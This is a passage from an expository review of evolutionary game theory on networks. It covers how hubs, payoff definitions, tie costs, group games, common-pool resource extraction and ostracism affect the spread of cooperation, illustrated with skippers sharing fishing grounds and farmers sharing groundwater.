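In the two-hub example, the defecting hub switches because it is tied to the cooperating one. When Santos and Pacheco removed ties between hubs, cooperation fell considerably but stayed above the level on regular networks.

In 2009, Poncela and colleagues built Barabási–Albert networks and then rewired the ties at random, so that every player kept the same degree but the hubs lost their special connections to each other. As temptation rose, cooperation declined faster than on the original networks, but it survived to higher temptations than on ordinary random networks. The cooperators split into several clusters in some runs, and few players cooperated all the time. At temptations between about 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept changing strategy.

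Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021) found in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* that more ties between hubs do not always help cooperation, although these experiments might suggest that they do. They began with Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players and average degree 4, and repeatedly swapped the ends of two ties, which leaves every player's degree unchanged. To measure how strongly hubs are tied to each other, they multiplied the degrees at the two ends of each tie, added up the products and divided the total by the highest one possible with the same degrees. This measure, $S$, is close to 1 when hubs mostly have ties to other hubs.

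Cooperation was highest when $S$ was between about 0.35 and 0.45, and declined above and below that range. When $S$ was close to 1, most hubs were defectors. Since all the networks had identical degrees, neither the average degree nor the number of hubs can explain the difference.

The two-hub example offers a likely reason. During the first few rounds, defecting hubs earn more than cooperating ones, and a cooperating hub is safe mainly because it rarely compares itself with another hub. If half of its ties led to hubs, it would make that comparison every other round and often switch to defection before the defecting hubs had lost their income. Hubs with a few ties to each other can convert the last defectors later without exposing the cooperators too early. Nath and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network of 10 players, in which a defecting hub tied directly to a cooperating one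 converts it with a probability of 0.207 per comparison, even though the temptation is only 1.01.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

So far, a player's income has been the sum of its payoffs over all ties. Averaging the payoffs instead changes the two-hub example. Once its small neighbours have copied it, the cooperating hub earns 1 from each of 40 of its 41 ties, or 0.98 per tie. If one of these neighbours then defects, and two of its three ties are to cooperators, it earns 3 in total while the hub earns 39. Per tie, however, the defector earns 1.0 and the hub only 0.95, so the hub may copy the defector if players compare averaged payoffs.

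Szolnoki and colleagues moved gradually from one definition to the other. They gave each player the payoff

$$\alpha P + (1-\alpha)\frac{P}{k}$$

where $P$ is the accumulated payoff, $k$ is the player's degree, and $\alpha$ runs from 1 (fully accumulated) to 0 (fully averaged). The fraction of cooperators fell steadily as $\alpha$ decreased. With fully averaged payoffs, cooperators practically died out above a temptation of 1.2, as on a regular network.

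Cooperators still occupied the hubs for nearly all values of $\alpha$, even when few other players cooperated, because a tiny advantage from having more ties was enough to keep them there. But as $\alpha$ approached 0, the hubs changed strategy much more often and no longer passed on cooperation reliably. For every $\alpha$ above 0, strategies mostly spread from players with many ties to players with few. At $\alpha = 0$, where payoffs were fully averaged, only players with few ties passed on their strategies.

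Whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged can also reverse the effect of average degree. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, simulated 5,000 players on scale-free networks with random wiring and average degrees from 4 to 16. All players defected at the start, and cooperators appeared only through random changes of strategy. A higher average degree reduced cooperation when payoffs were accumulated and increased it when they were averaged. The gap in cooperation therefore narrowed as average degree rose, although cooperators generally did better with accumulated payoffs.

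Ichinose and Sayama explain the two trends by what happens to a rare cooperator. If payoffs accumulate, having few ties helps cooperators, because each new one faces fewer defectors and can form a cluster more easily. If payoffs are averaged, more ties raise the chance that a rare cooperator has another cooperator among its neighbours. This second argument holds only while cooperators are rare, because once they are common, extra ties also give defectors more cooperators to exploit.

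These trends depend on the set-up. Santos and Pacheco did not find that a higher average degree reduces cooperation under accumulated payoffs, and Ichinose and Sayama attribute the disagreement to the starting conditions. Average degree mattered less when they began with half of the players cooperating. They also ran the donation game with the cost always 1 below the benefit, and the same pattern appeared only at $b = 1.1$, where $b/c$ is 11. At $b = 1.2$, where the ratio is 6, cooperation collapsed.

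More ties can help cooperation under averaged payoffs, although the rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$ suggests that they hinder it. On a regular network, averaging divides everyone's payoff by the same number, so the rule applies to both total and averaged payoffs. But the rule assumes weak selection and a cost for every neighbour helped. In Ichinose and Sayama's simplified prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator bears no cost for helping defectors, and payoffs strongly affect copying.

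Which definition is more realistic depends on what a tie represents. If each tie is a separate exchange, such as two skippers helping each other with repairs, a skipper with more partners can earn more in total. If a tie only means that two skippers each know how the other is doing, having twenty contacts doesn't by itself produce twenty times the catch. Hubs would then lack the large incomes that make them so influential in the simulations of Santos and Pacheco.

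### When ties cost something

Keeping up contacts takes time and money, even with people who give nothing in return. In a 2007 paper, *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Naoki Masuda charged every player a fee for each tie, whether the player cooperated or not. He found that even a fairly small fee removed the advantage that networks with hubs have in spreading cooperation.

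A fee has no effect on a regular network, because everyone pays the same total and players copy according to differences in payoff. On a network with hubs, it can reverse which players earn more. Suppose a hub with 40 ties and a player with 4 both cooperate in Santos and Pacheco's game, and half of each one's neighbours cooperate.

| Fee per tie | Hub with 40 ties | Player with 4 ties |
|---|---|---|
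| 0 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −8 | −0.8 |

When the fee per tie exceeds the average income from a tie, players with more ties lose more. Players with few ties then earn the most, and others copy them instead of the hubs. In the table this happens above a fee of 0.5, but where only a tenth of the neighbours cooperate, it happens above 0.1. The fee therefore harms cooperation most early on, when cooperators are scarce. If payoffs are averaged over ties, the fee lowers everyone's payoff by the same amount and doesn't affect whom players copy, but averaging also removes the hubs' income advantage.

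In a donation game, only cooperators bear the cost. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares two versions of this cost in networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4. Each pair of neighbours plays a two-person public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 and shared equally. At a factor of 1.5, a player who contributes 1 unit gets 0.75 back and gives the partner 0.75, so the net cost is 0.25 and the ratio of benefit to cost is 3.

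When cooperators contributed the full amount for every tie, they could dominate scale-free networks but not regular ones. Cooperation increased dramatically when each cooperator instead divided one fixed contribution among all its neighbours. Under this rule, a cooperating hub gives no more in total than any other cooperator, even though it has many more neighbours.

In all these models, players must interact with everyone they are tied to. *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions exhibits Red Queen and Black Queen* reports that participation costs can harm cooperation when interaction is forced, but can help when players can choose between institutions. If one institution is free and another charges for entry, defectors mostly join the free one, and cooperators can earn more by paying to interact with each other.

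### Neighbours' average degree under weak selection

When payoffs influence copying only slightly (weak selection), a hub's large income does less to attract followers. The hub still has great influence under death–birth updating, because it has many neighbours whose places it can fill when they die. Allen and colleagues show that if payoffs have no effect at all, the chance that a player's strategy takes over the population is proportional to the player's degree. In a network of 10,000 players with an average degree of 4, the chance is 0.5 per cent for a hub with 200 ties and 0.01 per cent for a player with 4. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that under weak selection a single cooperator is also more likely to take over if it has more neighbours.

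A defector in the same position has this advantage too, so it doesn't settle whether hubs favour cooperation. Konno's condition, based on the average degree of a player's neighbours, addresses that question. If players with many ties are no more likely than others to have ties to each other, the condition is

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}$$

Here $\langle k \rangle$ is the average degree and $\langle k^2 \rangle$ is the average of the squared degrees. The right-hand side exceeds $\langle k \rangle$ whenever degrees are unequal.

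The reasoning is the same as for regular networks, except that the players who compete for a vacant place have $\langle k^2 \rangle / \langle k \rangle$ ties on average, because they are neighbours of the player who dropped out. A competing cooperator incurs the cost of cooperation on every tie but gains only one extra benefit.

With an average degree of 4, the condition gives the following thresholds.

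| Population | $\langle k^2 \rangle$ | $b/c$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 4 ties | 16 | 4 |
| Random network | 20 | 5 |
| 90 per cent have 3 ties, 10 per cent have 13 | 25 | 6.25 |

For the last population, the average degree is $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 13 = 4$, and the average squared degree is $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 169 = 25$. In a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 players the threshold is above 10, and it rises without limit as the network grows. Konno concludes that regular networks favour cooperation most and scale-free networks least, which is the opposite of what Santos and Pacheco found.

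Konno also infers that scale-free networks favour cooperation more when the population is small, because the biggest hubs are then smaller. But the finite-population correction for regular networks makes cooperation harder in small populations, where neighbours make up a larger share of the total. The benefit of a small population is therefore less certain than the formula implies.

Konno's simulations agree with the condition, but they are a weak test of what hubs do. The scale-free networks had 600 players, and very large hubs were extremely rare because the share of players with $k$ ties fell off roughly as $1/k^{7.5}$, compared with $1/k^3$ in a Barabási–Albert network. Allen and colleagues compared the neighbours' average degree with the exact threshold for 1.3 million random networks. The neighbours' average degree was a reasonable approximation for many of them, but networks with the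 same average still had considerably different thresholds.

### Stars

A star is an extreme case of inequality, in which one hub has ties to many players, called leaves, who have no other ties. Allen and colleagues show that under death–birth updating, selection does not favour cooperation on a star, however high the ratio of benefit to cost.

When a leaf of a star drops out, the hub fills its place whatever the hub earns, because it is the leaf's only neighbour. When the hub drops out, the leaves compete for its place. They all received the same from the hub, but the cooperators among them also paid a cost, so cooperating can only reduce a player's chances. In the random-walk method, this appears as $t_3 = t_1$, because a walker alternates between hub and leaves, and three steps lead to the same kind of place as one.

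Santos and Pacheco's rule leads to a different outcome on the same network. A leaf compares its payoff with the hub's, and when payoffs are accumulated, the hub of a mostly cooperating star earns far more than any leaf. Nath and colleagues note that a star resists defection as long as its hub cooperates.

Allen and colleagues found that, under weak selection, the threshold for cooperation falls from infinity for a single star to 2.5 when one tie joins the hubs of two equal stars with many leaves. Joining the stars through a leaf of each gives a threshold of 3. These thresholds assume averaged payoffs, so hubs can help cooperators even without the large incomes they get when payoffs accumulate.

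For two joined stars of 100 leaves each, Konno's formula gives a threshold of about 51, the neighbours' average degree, but the exact threshold for large stars is 2.5. The two calculations define payoffs differently, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the threshold for joined stars is even lower with accumulated payoffs. Leaves copy only their own hub, so each star becomes uniform long before the hubs influence each other. A hub with $n$ cooperating leaves then earns about $n(b-c)$, while a hub whose leaves all defect earns almost nothing. The cooperating hub therefore earns more whenever $b$ exceeds $c$, and the random-walk method, applied to accumulated payoffs, gives a threshold that approaches 1 as the stars grow. With averaged payoffs, the hub's lead is much smaller, and cooperating leaves lose to defecting leaves in the same star, which raises the threshold to 2.5.

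Whether hubs spread cooperation depends mainly on whether their neighbours copy them. If they do, a cooperating hub ends up surrounded by cooperators and a defecting hub by defectors, so each hub's income reflects its own strategy. In the simulations of Santos and Pacheco, neighbours copy the hub because its income is much larger than anyone else's. On joined stars, they copy it because they have nobody else to copy. Neither reason applies under Konno's assumptions. Payoffs hardly affect whom a neighbour copies, so a neighbour with three ties copies the hub only about a third of the time. A cooperating hub with 40 ties therefore has, on average, just one more cooperating neighbour than a defector would have in its place.

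Strength of selection therefore best explains Konno's disagreement with Santos and Pacheco. Both models add up payoffs, so accumulating payoffs can't be the reason. Konno's cooperators also pay for each neighbour, but cooperators who paid for each tie could still dominate scale-free networks in the two-person public goods game. The two models also use different update rules, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of selection strength. Among simulations with strong selection, hubs help greatly or hardly at all depending on how payoffs are defined.

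*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2023) models players who copy each other's games as well as strategies, and who compare total payoffs. Unequal degrees considerably increased cooperation in this model too.

### Joining groups together

Joining two stars is one way to connect groups that can't sustain cooperation alone. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) derives exact thresholds for many arrangements, using death–birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs. The table gives the results for stars with very many leaves, in networks whose average degree is close to 2.

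| Arrangement | $b/c$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| A single star | No ratio is enough |
| Two equal stars, hubs tied directly | 2.5 |
| Two equal stars, hubs tied through one intermediary | 3 |
| Two stars, one with ten times as many leaves, hubs tied directly | 4.5 |
| A central player tied to many hubs, each with many more leaves | 2 |
| Ten equal stars with their hubs in a ring | 1.6 |
| Very many equal stars with their hubs in a ring | 1.5 |

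A ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, has a threshold of 2. The last two arrangements have almost the same average degree but lower thresholds. They are rare exceptions to the pattern in Allen and colleagues' random networks, where the threshold always exceeded the average degree. Inequality between the stars harms cooperation, as the two unequal stars show.

Groups without hubs gain much less from a connection. Selection never favours cooperation within a group whose members are all tied to one another. Fotouhi and colleagues found that a single tie between two such groups makes cooperation possible in principle, but the threshold grows with the square of the group size. Placing two intermediaries in a row between the groups reduces it to about four times the group size, or about 80 for groups of 20, if groups that size are large enough for the formula to be accurate. For joined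 stars, by contrast, the threshold hardly depends on the number of leaves.

Selection can also favour cooperation on a single star if players sometimes play a second game in place of the donation game, according to *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (February 2026). The same is true of a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else. On a wheel, which is a star whose leaves also form a ring, the donation game alone allows cooperation only with more than 8 players. For larger wheels, mixing the games lowers the threshold for cooperation to a value between those of the two games.

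## Overlapping groups: players who share several pools

A fishing ground usually has more than two users, and a skipper may work several grounds with different people on each. To represent this, modellers let players belong to several groups. Hubs then matter in a new way, because players with more ties also belong to more groups.

### One group around every player

Santos, Santos and Pacheco introduced the standard version in 2008. Every player is the centre of one group, made up of that player and all their neighbours, and each group plays a public goods game. A player with $k$ ties therefore belongs to $k+1$ groups. On a square grid, everyone belongs to 5 groups of 5. A hub with 40 ties belongs to 41 groups, and its own group has 41 members.

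Players add up their payoffs from all their groups and copy neighbours with higher payoffs, much as in Santos and Pacheco's two-player game. Perc and colleagues describe two rules for contributions, as in the two-person public goods game. Under the first, a cooperator puts 1 unit into every group, so a hub with 40 ties contributes 41 units while a player with 4 ties contributes 5. Under the second, a cooperator divides 1 unit equally among all their groups, so the hub puts 1/41 into each.

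Suppose the multiplier is 3, everyone except the hub has 4 ties, and half of the other players cooperate. The table compares the hub with a player far from it.

| Contribution | Player | Payoff if defecting | Payoff if cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit per group | Hub with 40 ties | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 unit per group | Player with 4 ties | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 unit in total | Hub with 40 ties | 9.9 | 9.5 |
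| 1 unit in total | Player with 4 ties | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Cooperating lowers the payoff of the player with 4 ties by a third under both rules. It also lowers the hub's payoff by a third if the hub contributes a fixed amount to each group, but by only 4 per cent if the hub contributes a fixed total. Under the second rule, a cooperating hub earns almost as much as a defecting one and far more than its neighbours, so they copy it. As in two-player games, a hub's income rises when its neighbours copy its cooperation and falls when they copy its defection.

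Simulations agree with this calculation. Perc and colleagues report that when each cooperator contributes a fixed total, cooperation becomes viable on networks with unequal degrees once the multiplier reaches 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value that grids require. With an average degree of 4, the multiplier would have to be 1.5 instead of more than 3. Cooperators can take over such networks completely at multipliers too low for any cooperation on regular networks. Hubs help much less when cooperators contribute a fixed amount to each group.

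Whether a fixed total or a payment per game is more realistic depends on what players contribute. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) links a fixed total to a finite resource that a player divides among several games, and payments per game to costs that add up, such as taxes. For example, a skipper with ten free days a year to spend on repairing shared moorings has a fixed total, while one who pays a fee to every harbour association pays per game.

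Other changes that favour hubs have similar effects. According to Perc and colleagues, cooperation declines if cooperators with more ties contribute more, but thrives if the best-connected members receive the biggest share of each group's pot. Ties between players of similar degree reduce the hubs' advantage, as *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) also notes.

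The advantage also depends on players copying whoever earns more. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) adds conformity, the tendency to adopt strategies common among one's neighbours. A hub that considers only payoffs rarely copies a lower-earning neighbour, but a conforming hub may, which makes its advantage fragile. The paper attributes the original effect mainly to cooperators paying into each group separately, but Santos, Santos and Pacheco found the strongest effect when cooperators split a fixed total among their groups.

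### Separating group size from the number of groups

In the standard model, a hub belongs to many groups and also has an unusually large group of its own. Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, separated these two features by giving all groups the same size, between 3 and 5, and varying only how many groups each of 5,000 players belonged to. These numbers varied moderately in one type of network, as degrees do in a random network, and followed a scale-free distribution in the other.

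When cooperators contributed a fixed amount to each of their groups, cooperation began in both scale-free and random networks at a multiplier of about half the group size, or 2.5 in groups of five. Above that point, it rose faster in the random networks, so hubs no longer helped. When cooperators instead split a fixed total among their groups, cooperation began at a multiplier of about a fifth of the group size in the scale-free networks and about half in the random networks. But under this rule too, the random networks had more cooperators at high multipliers in groups of four and five.

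A multiplier equal to a fifth of the group size is about 0.6 in groups of three, so if all three members contribute 1 unit, each gets back only 0.6. The group would be better off if nobody contributed. Cooperation can still spread at this multiplier because cooperating hubs collect from many groups, so their neighbours copy them. A high fraction of cooperators is therefore not always good for the players.

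Cooperation also depends on whom players can copy. In the standard model, a player shares groups with neighbours' neighbours but copies only direct neighbours. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, let players copy anyone with whom they shared a group. On Barabási–Albert networks, this cancelled the advantage of hubs. The reason can be seen in a star network, where all the leaves belong to the hub's group and so can now copy each other as well as the hub. Unless the multiplier is high, defecting leaves earn more than cooperating ones, so defection can spread among them without passing through the hub. Cooperation partly recovered when players were more likely to copy those with whom they shared small groups.

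Peña and Rochat also varied group sizes and memberships separately. Unequal group sizes helped cooperators at low multipliers and harmed them at high ones, while unequal numbers of groups per player raised cooperation more consistently. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, in contrast, found no benefit from hubs when cooperators contributed separately to each group. The results may differ because Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues compared hubs with moderate inequality, which may already provide most of the benefit, whereas Peña and Rochat compared them with complete equality. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also weighted the choice of whom to copy differently.

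### Thresholds under weak selection

Groups also change the results under weak selection. Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, used the random-walk method to calculate the lowest multiplier at which selection favours cooperators on any network. Each player again has a group, cooperators contribute separately to each of their groups, and players compare payoffs averaged over their groups.

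With death–birth updating, the threshold multiplier on a large square grid is 3.57 when everyone has 4 neighbours and 5.79 when everyone has 8. It also rises with average degree in random networks of 100 players. By this measure, more neighbours make cooperation harder, as in the donation game. However, more neighbours also mean larger groups, and the threshold divided by group size falls from 0.71 to 0.64 on the grid. Extra neighbours therefore help cooperators there when the measure is the share of a contribution that returns to the contributor. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) compares groups of two and three while keeping the number of groups per player fixed. Cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost in the larger groups.

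The group game differs most from the donation game on a star. No benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation in the donation game, but Wang and Su find that a multiplier above 4 is enough in the group game. Each leaf belongs to two groups, its own group of two and the hub's large group. When the hub drops out, the leaves compete for its place. A leaf that contributes $c$ to both groups pays $2c$ and gets $rc/2$ back from its own group. All the leaves receive the same payoff from the hub's group, so a cooperating leaf earns more than a defecting one if $rc/2 > 2c$, or $r > 4$.

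At that multiplier, however, a leaf would gain by contributing even if nobody copied anyone. In a public goods game, a contributor gets part of the contribution back, whereas in the donation game all of it goes to someone else. This accounts for at least part of the difference between the two games. The network itself helps cooperation more when the hubs of two stars are linked. If players compare accumulated payoffs under death–birth updating, the threshold then falls to 1, the point at which cooperation starts to benefit the group.

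Wang and Su also varied how strongly newcomers preferred to form ties with well-connected players. A stronger preference made degrees more unequal, which first lowered the threshold slightly and then raised it. In their simulations with an average degree of about 4, small-world networks were the best for cooperators and scale-free networks the worst. Weak selection therefore removes most of the hubs' benefit in group games too.

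Group games have been suggested as an explanation for why cooperation is so common, because almost any network can support cooperation in them. Among all 12,111 networks of 3 to 8 players, only the fully connected ones could not. But the multiplier needed is sometimes very high. In a real network of 29 school pupils with about 10.5 ties each, it must exceed a threshold between 15.1 and 22.4, depending on the update rule and the definition of payoffs. The average group there has 11.5 members, so at such a multiplier, pupils would get back more than they put into a group of that size, and most of the groups would no longer pose a dilemma.

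### Players who move between groups

Players can also use ties to reach new groups. In *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks* (Erovenko and Broom, 2024), each of 50 players has a home on a network of 50 places. In each of ten steps, players stay or move to a neighbouring place, then play a public goods game with whoever is there. A cooperator pays 0.04 and produces 0.4, which the others in the group share equally. Players tend to stay where cooperators outnumber defectors and to leave where they don't, and each move lowers a player's payoff. After the ten steps, players return home, where successful players are more likely to pass on their strategy to someone nearby.

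Erovenko and Broom measured the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population playing the opposite strategy, not the fraction of cooperators. They compared this chance with the $1/N$ benchmark, here 1/50. When every place was connected to every other, a defector's chance of taking over from cooperators was below 1/50 at every movement cost they tried. On a star, it was above 1/50 at every cost, and on a ring, only when the cost was high.

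Random networks with few ties produced varied results, and the sparsest Barabási–Albert networks behaved much like the star. These differences disappeared with more ties. The table gives the lowest average degree at which selection favoured the same strategies as on a fully connected network.

| Network of 50 places | Average degree |
|---|---|
| Random regular | 6 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 9.8 |
| Barabási–Albert | 10.6 |
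| Watts–Strogatz | 12 |

These values apply when new strategies arise rarely. When half of the players cooperated at the start, the regular networks needed an average degree of 10 and the Watts–Strogatz networks needed 18.

More ties generally protected established cooperators in this model, although the rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$ suggests the opposite. Ties here are routes to other groups, so cooperators who leave a group of defectors can regroup elsewhere more easily when they have many ties. In sparse networks with hubs, most groups form at the hubs, where defectors easily find them. Similarly, a skipper who knows many harbours can leave a ground that others overfish if there is somewhere better to go.

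### Resources that degrade as people use them

The results so far concern how many players cooperate or how likely cooperators are to take over. In common-pool resource games, the amount players extract matters more directly.

Schauf and Oh (2021), in *Myopic reallocation of extraction improves collective outcomes in networked common-pool resource games*, modelled extraction without dividing users into cooperators and defectors. Their networks are bipartite, meaning that ties run only between users and the resources they can use. A user's degree is their number of resources, and a resource's degree is its number of users.

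User $a$ puts effort $q_{as}$ into resource $s$. Each unit of effort brings in $b_s$, the quality of the resource, which falls as the total effort $Q_s$ of all its users rises:

$$b_s = \alpha - \beta Q_s$$

The user's payoff is

$$f_a = \sum_s q_{as}\,b_s - \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big(\sum_s q_{as}\Big)^2$$

The last term is the cost of effort, which increases faster as a user works more in total. If $\gamma$ is zero, we can consider each resource separately, and in the Nash equilibrium each of its $n$ users puts in an effort of $\alpha/[\beta(n+1)]$. The table shows the result for $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

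| Users of the resource | Total effort | Quality | Combined payoff | Share of the best possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18% |

A sole user of a resource chooses the effort that yields the most. When more users share the resource, each bears a smaller part of the loss from overuse, so adding users to every resource makes overuse worse.

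Total damage is lower when users are spread unevenly across resources. Two fishing grounds with five users each yield a combined payoff of 0.28, but a ground with one user and a ground with nine yield 0.34. Each user added to a ground does less harm than the one before, and the almost empty ground stays in good condition. Schauf and Oh found the same pattern in networks of 50 users and 50 resources with an average degree of 5. Networks where the number of users varied more between resources did better at equilibrium. Variation in the number of resources per user mattered less, and only when effort was costly. Users with many resources then put less effort into each one, which slightly raised the combined payoff.

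### Shifting effort to better resources

Schauf and Oh then let users move effort from lower-quality to higher-quality resources while keeping their total effort fixed. Suppose five skippers fish ground B and two of them also fish ground A. At equilibrium, a unit of effort brings in 0.33 at A and 0.17 at B. The two skippers move some of their effort to A until a unit brings in 0.25 at both grounds. The combined payoff of all five rises from 0.361 to 0.375.

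For a given total effort $Q$, the payoff from two identical grounds is $Q - Q_A^2 - Q_B^2$, which is highest when the effort is split equally. Schauf and Oh prove that shifting effort in this way never lowers the collective payoff before costs and raises it whenever qualities differ at the start. The gains were larger in networks where the number of users per resource was more unequal.

The skippers who move can end up worse off. In the example, the two who move each earn 0.125 instead of 0.139, because they ignore how their extra effort lowers the quality of A. The other three each earn 0.042 instead of 0.028. On average over the networks of Schauf and Oh, users gained in proportion to their number of resources when effort was free. When effort was costly, users with few resources gained more, and those with many could lose.

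Shifting effort also achieves only about a tenth of the possible gain, since the five skippers could earn 0.5 together if they reduced their total effort from 1.5 to 1. Schauf and Oh likewise found that users would gain much more by extracting less.

Schauf and Oh's model fixes how much users work and lets them choose where. In the networked public goods game, players choose whether to contribute but not where, so a cooperator must give to all their groups, including those full of defectors. Schauf and Oh argue that if cooperators could give only to cooperative groups, they would no longer bring cooperation into the others. The results of Santos, Santos and Pacheco therefore depend on players being unable to choose among their groups.

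### Resources that collapse

The same two researchers later modelled resources whose quality collapses suddenly instead of declining gradually, again with 50 users and 50 resources. A viable resource returns 1 per unit of effort. If total effort exceeds 1, the resource becomes depleted and returns nothing until total effort falls below 0.001. Users increase their effort on viable resources and reduce it on depleted ones, so each resource keeps collapsing and recovering.

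In this model, networks with more unequal degrees, among either users or resources, had lower extraction, lower average quality and lower collective wealth. Users with many resources work more in total, so their marginal cost of effort is higher and they quickly abandon a depleted resource. Users with few resources withdraw more slowly. Since a resource recovers only when almost all effort has stopped, the slowest users keep it depleted. Crowded resources were also in worse condition than those with few users, although people extracted less from them.

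The study also tested a rule under which users raise or lower their effort on all their resources by the same amount. This reduced collective wealth on networks with equal degrees but increased it on networks with very unequal degrees. Crowded resources tended to stay depleted under this rule, so their many users held back everywhere, which kept the less crowded resources viable. When users could learn from experience how to adjust their effort, those with more than about six resources almost entirely gave up the rule, even though the population earned more on unequal networks when everyone followed it.

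## Social sanctions: why more ties can protect a shared resource

Clusters alone give cooperators no advantage when everyone draws on a single resource, because their restraint benefits distant defectors as much as their own neighbours. If defectors harvest 2.5 times as much as cooperators, they earn about 2.5 times as much, whoever their neighbours are.

Ties can matter again if neighbours respond to each other's harvests. In many fishing and farming communities, people who take too much lose the help and goodwill of those around them. How much this affects them depends on whom they know, so the network influences the outcome even though the resource is open to everyone.

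### The ostracism model

Tavoni, Schlüter and Levin (2011), in *The survival of the conformist*, modelled farmers who pump water from a common underground reservoir. Cooperators keep to an agreed limit and refuse to help those who exceed it, for example by not lending them machinery or transport to market. The water stock $R$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = I - D\left(\frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right)^2 - ER$$

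Water flows in at a constant rate $I$. The second term is natural loss, which increases as the reservoir fills and equals the inflow when the stock reaches $R_{\max}$. The third is what the farmers pump, which depends on the stock and on their total effort $E$. With $N$ farmers, of whom a fraction $x$ cooperate,

$$E = N e\,[x + \mu(1-x)]$$

where $e$ is a cooperator's effort and $\mu$ is how many times as much effort a defector puts in. Tavoni and colleagues set $e$ at the level that earns the group the most, and let $\mu$ rise to 3.78, the level at the Nash equilibrium. If everyone cooperates, the stock settles at 85 out of a maximum of 200. If everyone pumps at the Nash level, it settles at 27. It never reaches zero because the inflow doesn't depend on how much water is left. A fish stock, which has to breed its own replacements, has no such protection.

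The farmers together produce $Y = 10E^{0.6}R^{0.2}$, so production rises with effort and with the stock, but less than proportionally. Each farmer receives a share in proportion to effort and pays a cost $w$ per unit of effort:

$$\pi_i = e_i\left(\frac{Y}{E} - w\right)$$

A cooperator keeps the whole of this payoff, $\pi_C$. A defector's payoff $\pi_D$ is $\mu$ times as large, but ostracism reduces it to

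$$U_D = \pi_D - \omega(x)\,\frac{\pi_D - \pi_C}{\pi_D}$$

The fraction in this formula makes the penalty larger for farmers who exceed the limit by more. It is 0.5 for a defector who puts in twice a cooperator's effort and 0.6 for one who puts in 2.5 times as much. The function $\omega(x)$ is the strength of ostracism, which depends on how many farmers cooperate:

$$\omega(x) = h\,e^{\,t e^{g x}}$$

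Here $h = 0.34$ is the maximum strength of ostracism, $t = -150$ sets how many cooperators are needed before it has any effect, and $g = -10$ sets how quickly it then grows. Ostracism has almost no effect when 30 per cent of the farmers cooperate, but it reaches 36 per cent of its maximum strength when half of them do and 87 per cent when seven in ten do.

Rearranging the payoffs shows that cooperators earn more than defectors if $\omega(x) > \pi_D$. Both sides rise with the number of cooperators. The right side rises because restraint leaves more water in the reservoir, which makes defecting more profitable. The table applies this condition to 50 farmers when defectors put in 2.5 times as much effort as cooperators. It assumes the stock has settled and gives payoffs in thousandths.

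| Cooperators | Stock | Cooperator earns | Defector earns before ostracism | Defector earns after ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 57 | 142 | 142 |
| 40% | 51 | 75 | 186 | 173 |
| 60% | 59 | 97 | 243 | 102 |
| 70% | 64 | 111 | 278 | 100 |
| 80% | 70 | 127 | 318 | 124 |
| 90% | 77 | 146 | 366 | 165 |

Cooperators do better than defectors only when they make up between about 62 and 82 per cent of the community. If their share starts below 62 per cent, cooperation dies out, and if it starts higher, it settles at about 82 per cent, with some farmers still overusing the water. Everyone can end up cooperating only if defectors put in less than about twice a cooperator's effort, because ostracism then outweighs the gain from overuse even when the reservoir is in its best state.

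A poorer resource can help cooperators. Tavoni and colleagues argue that an unsteady inflow lowers the resource's average stock, which reduces what defectors earn but leaves ostracism as strong as before. The fraction of cooperators then rises.

### Placing the model on a network

In this version, a defector faces the disapproval of the whole community. Chung, Chew and Lai (2013), in *Influence of network structure on cooperative dynamics in coupled socio-ecological systems*, made ostracism depend on a player's contacts instead. They found that cooperation spreads easily where virtually everyone knows everyone else, but not where people have fewer ties. This is the opposite of the rule that $b/c$ must exceed $k$, under which having fewer neighbours helps cooperators.

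Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of farmers cooperate, that they are placed at random in the network, and that defectors again put in 2.5 times as much effort. A cooperator earns 111. A defector with only four contacts may have a larger or smaller share of cooperators among them than the community average.

| Cooperators among the four contacts | Share of defectors | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
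| 0 or 1 | 8% | 278 |
| 2 | 26% | 203 |
| 3 | 41% | 90 |
| 4 | 24% | 75 |

When ties are few, the average defector earns 132, more than a cooperator. About a third of defectors have two or fewer cooperating contacts, and they earn so much that their neighbours are likely to copy them. Each neighbour who does weakens ostracism further, and a pocket of defectors forms in which nobody objects to overuse. When everyone has 99 contacts, close to 70 per cent of the contacts of almost every defector are cooperators, and the average defector earns about 102. The same community can therefore lose cooperators when ties are few and gain them when ties are many.

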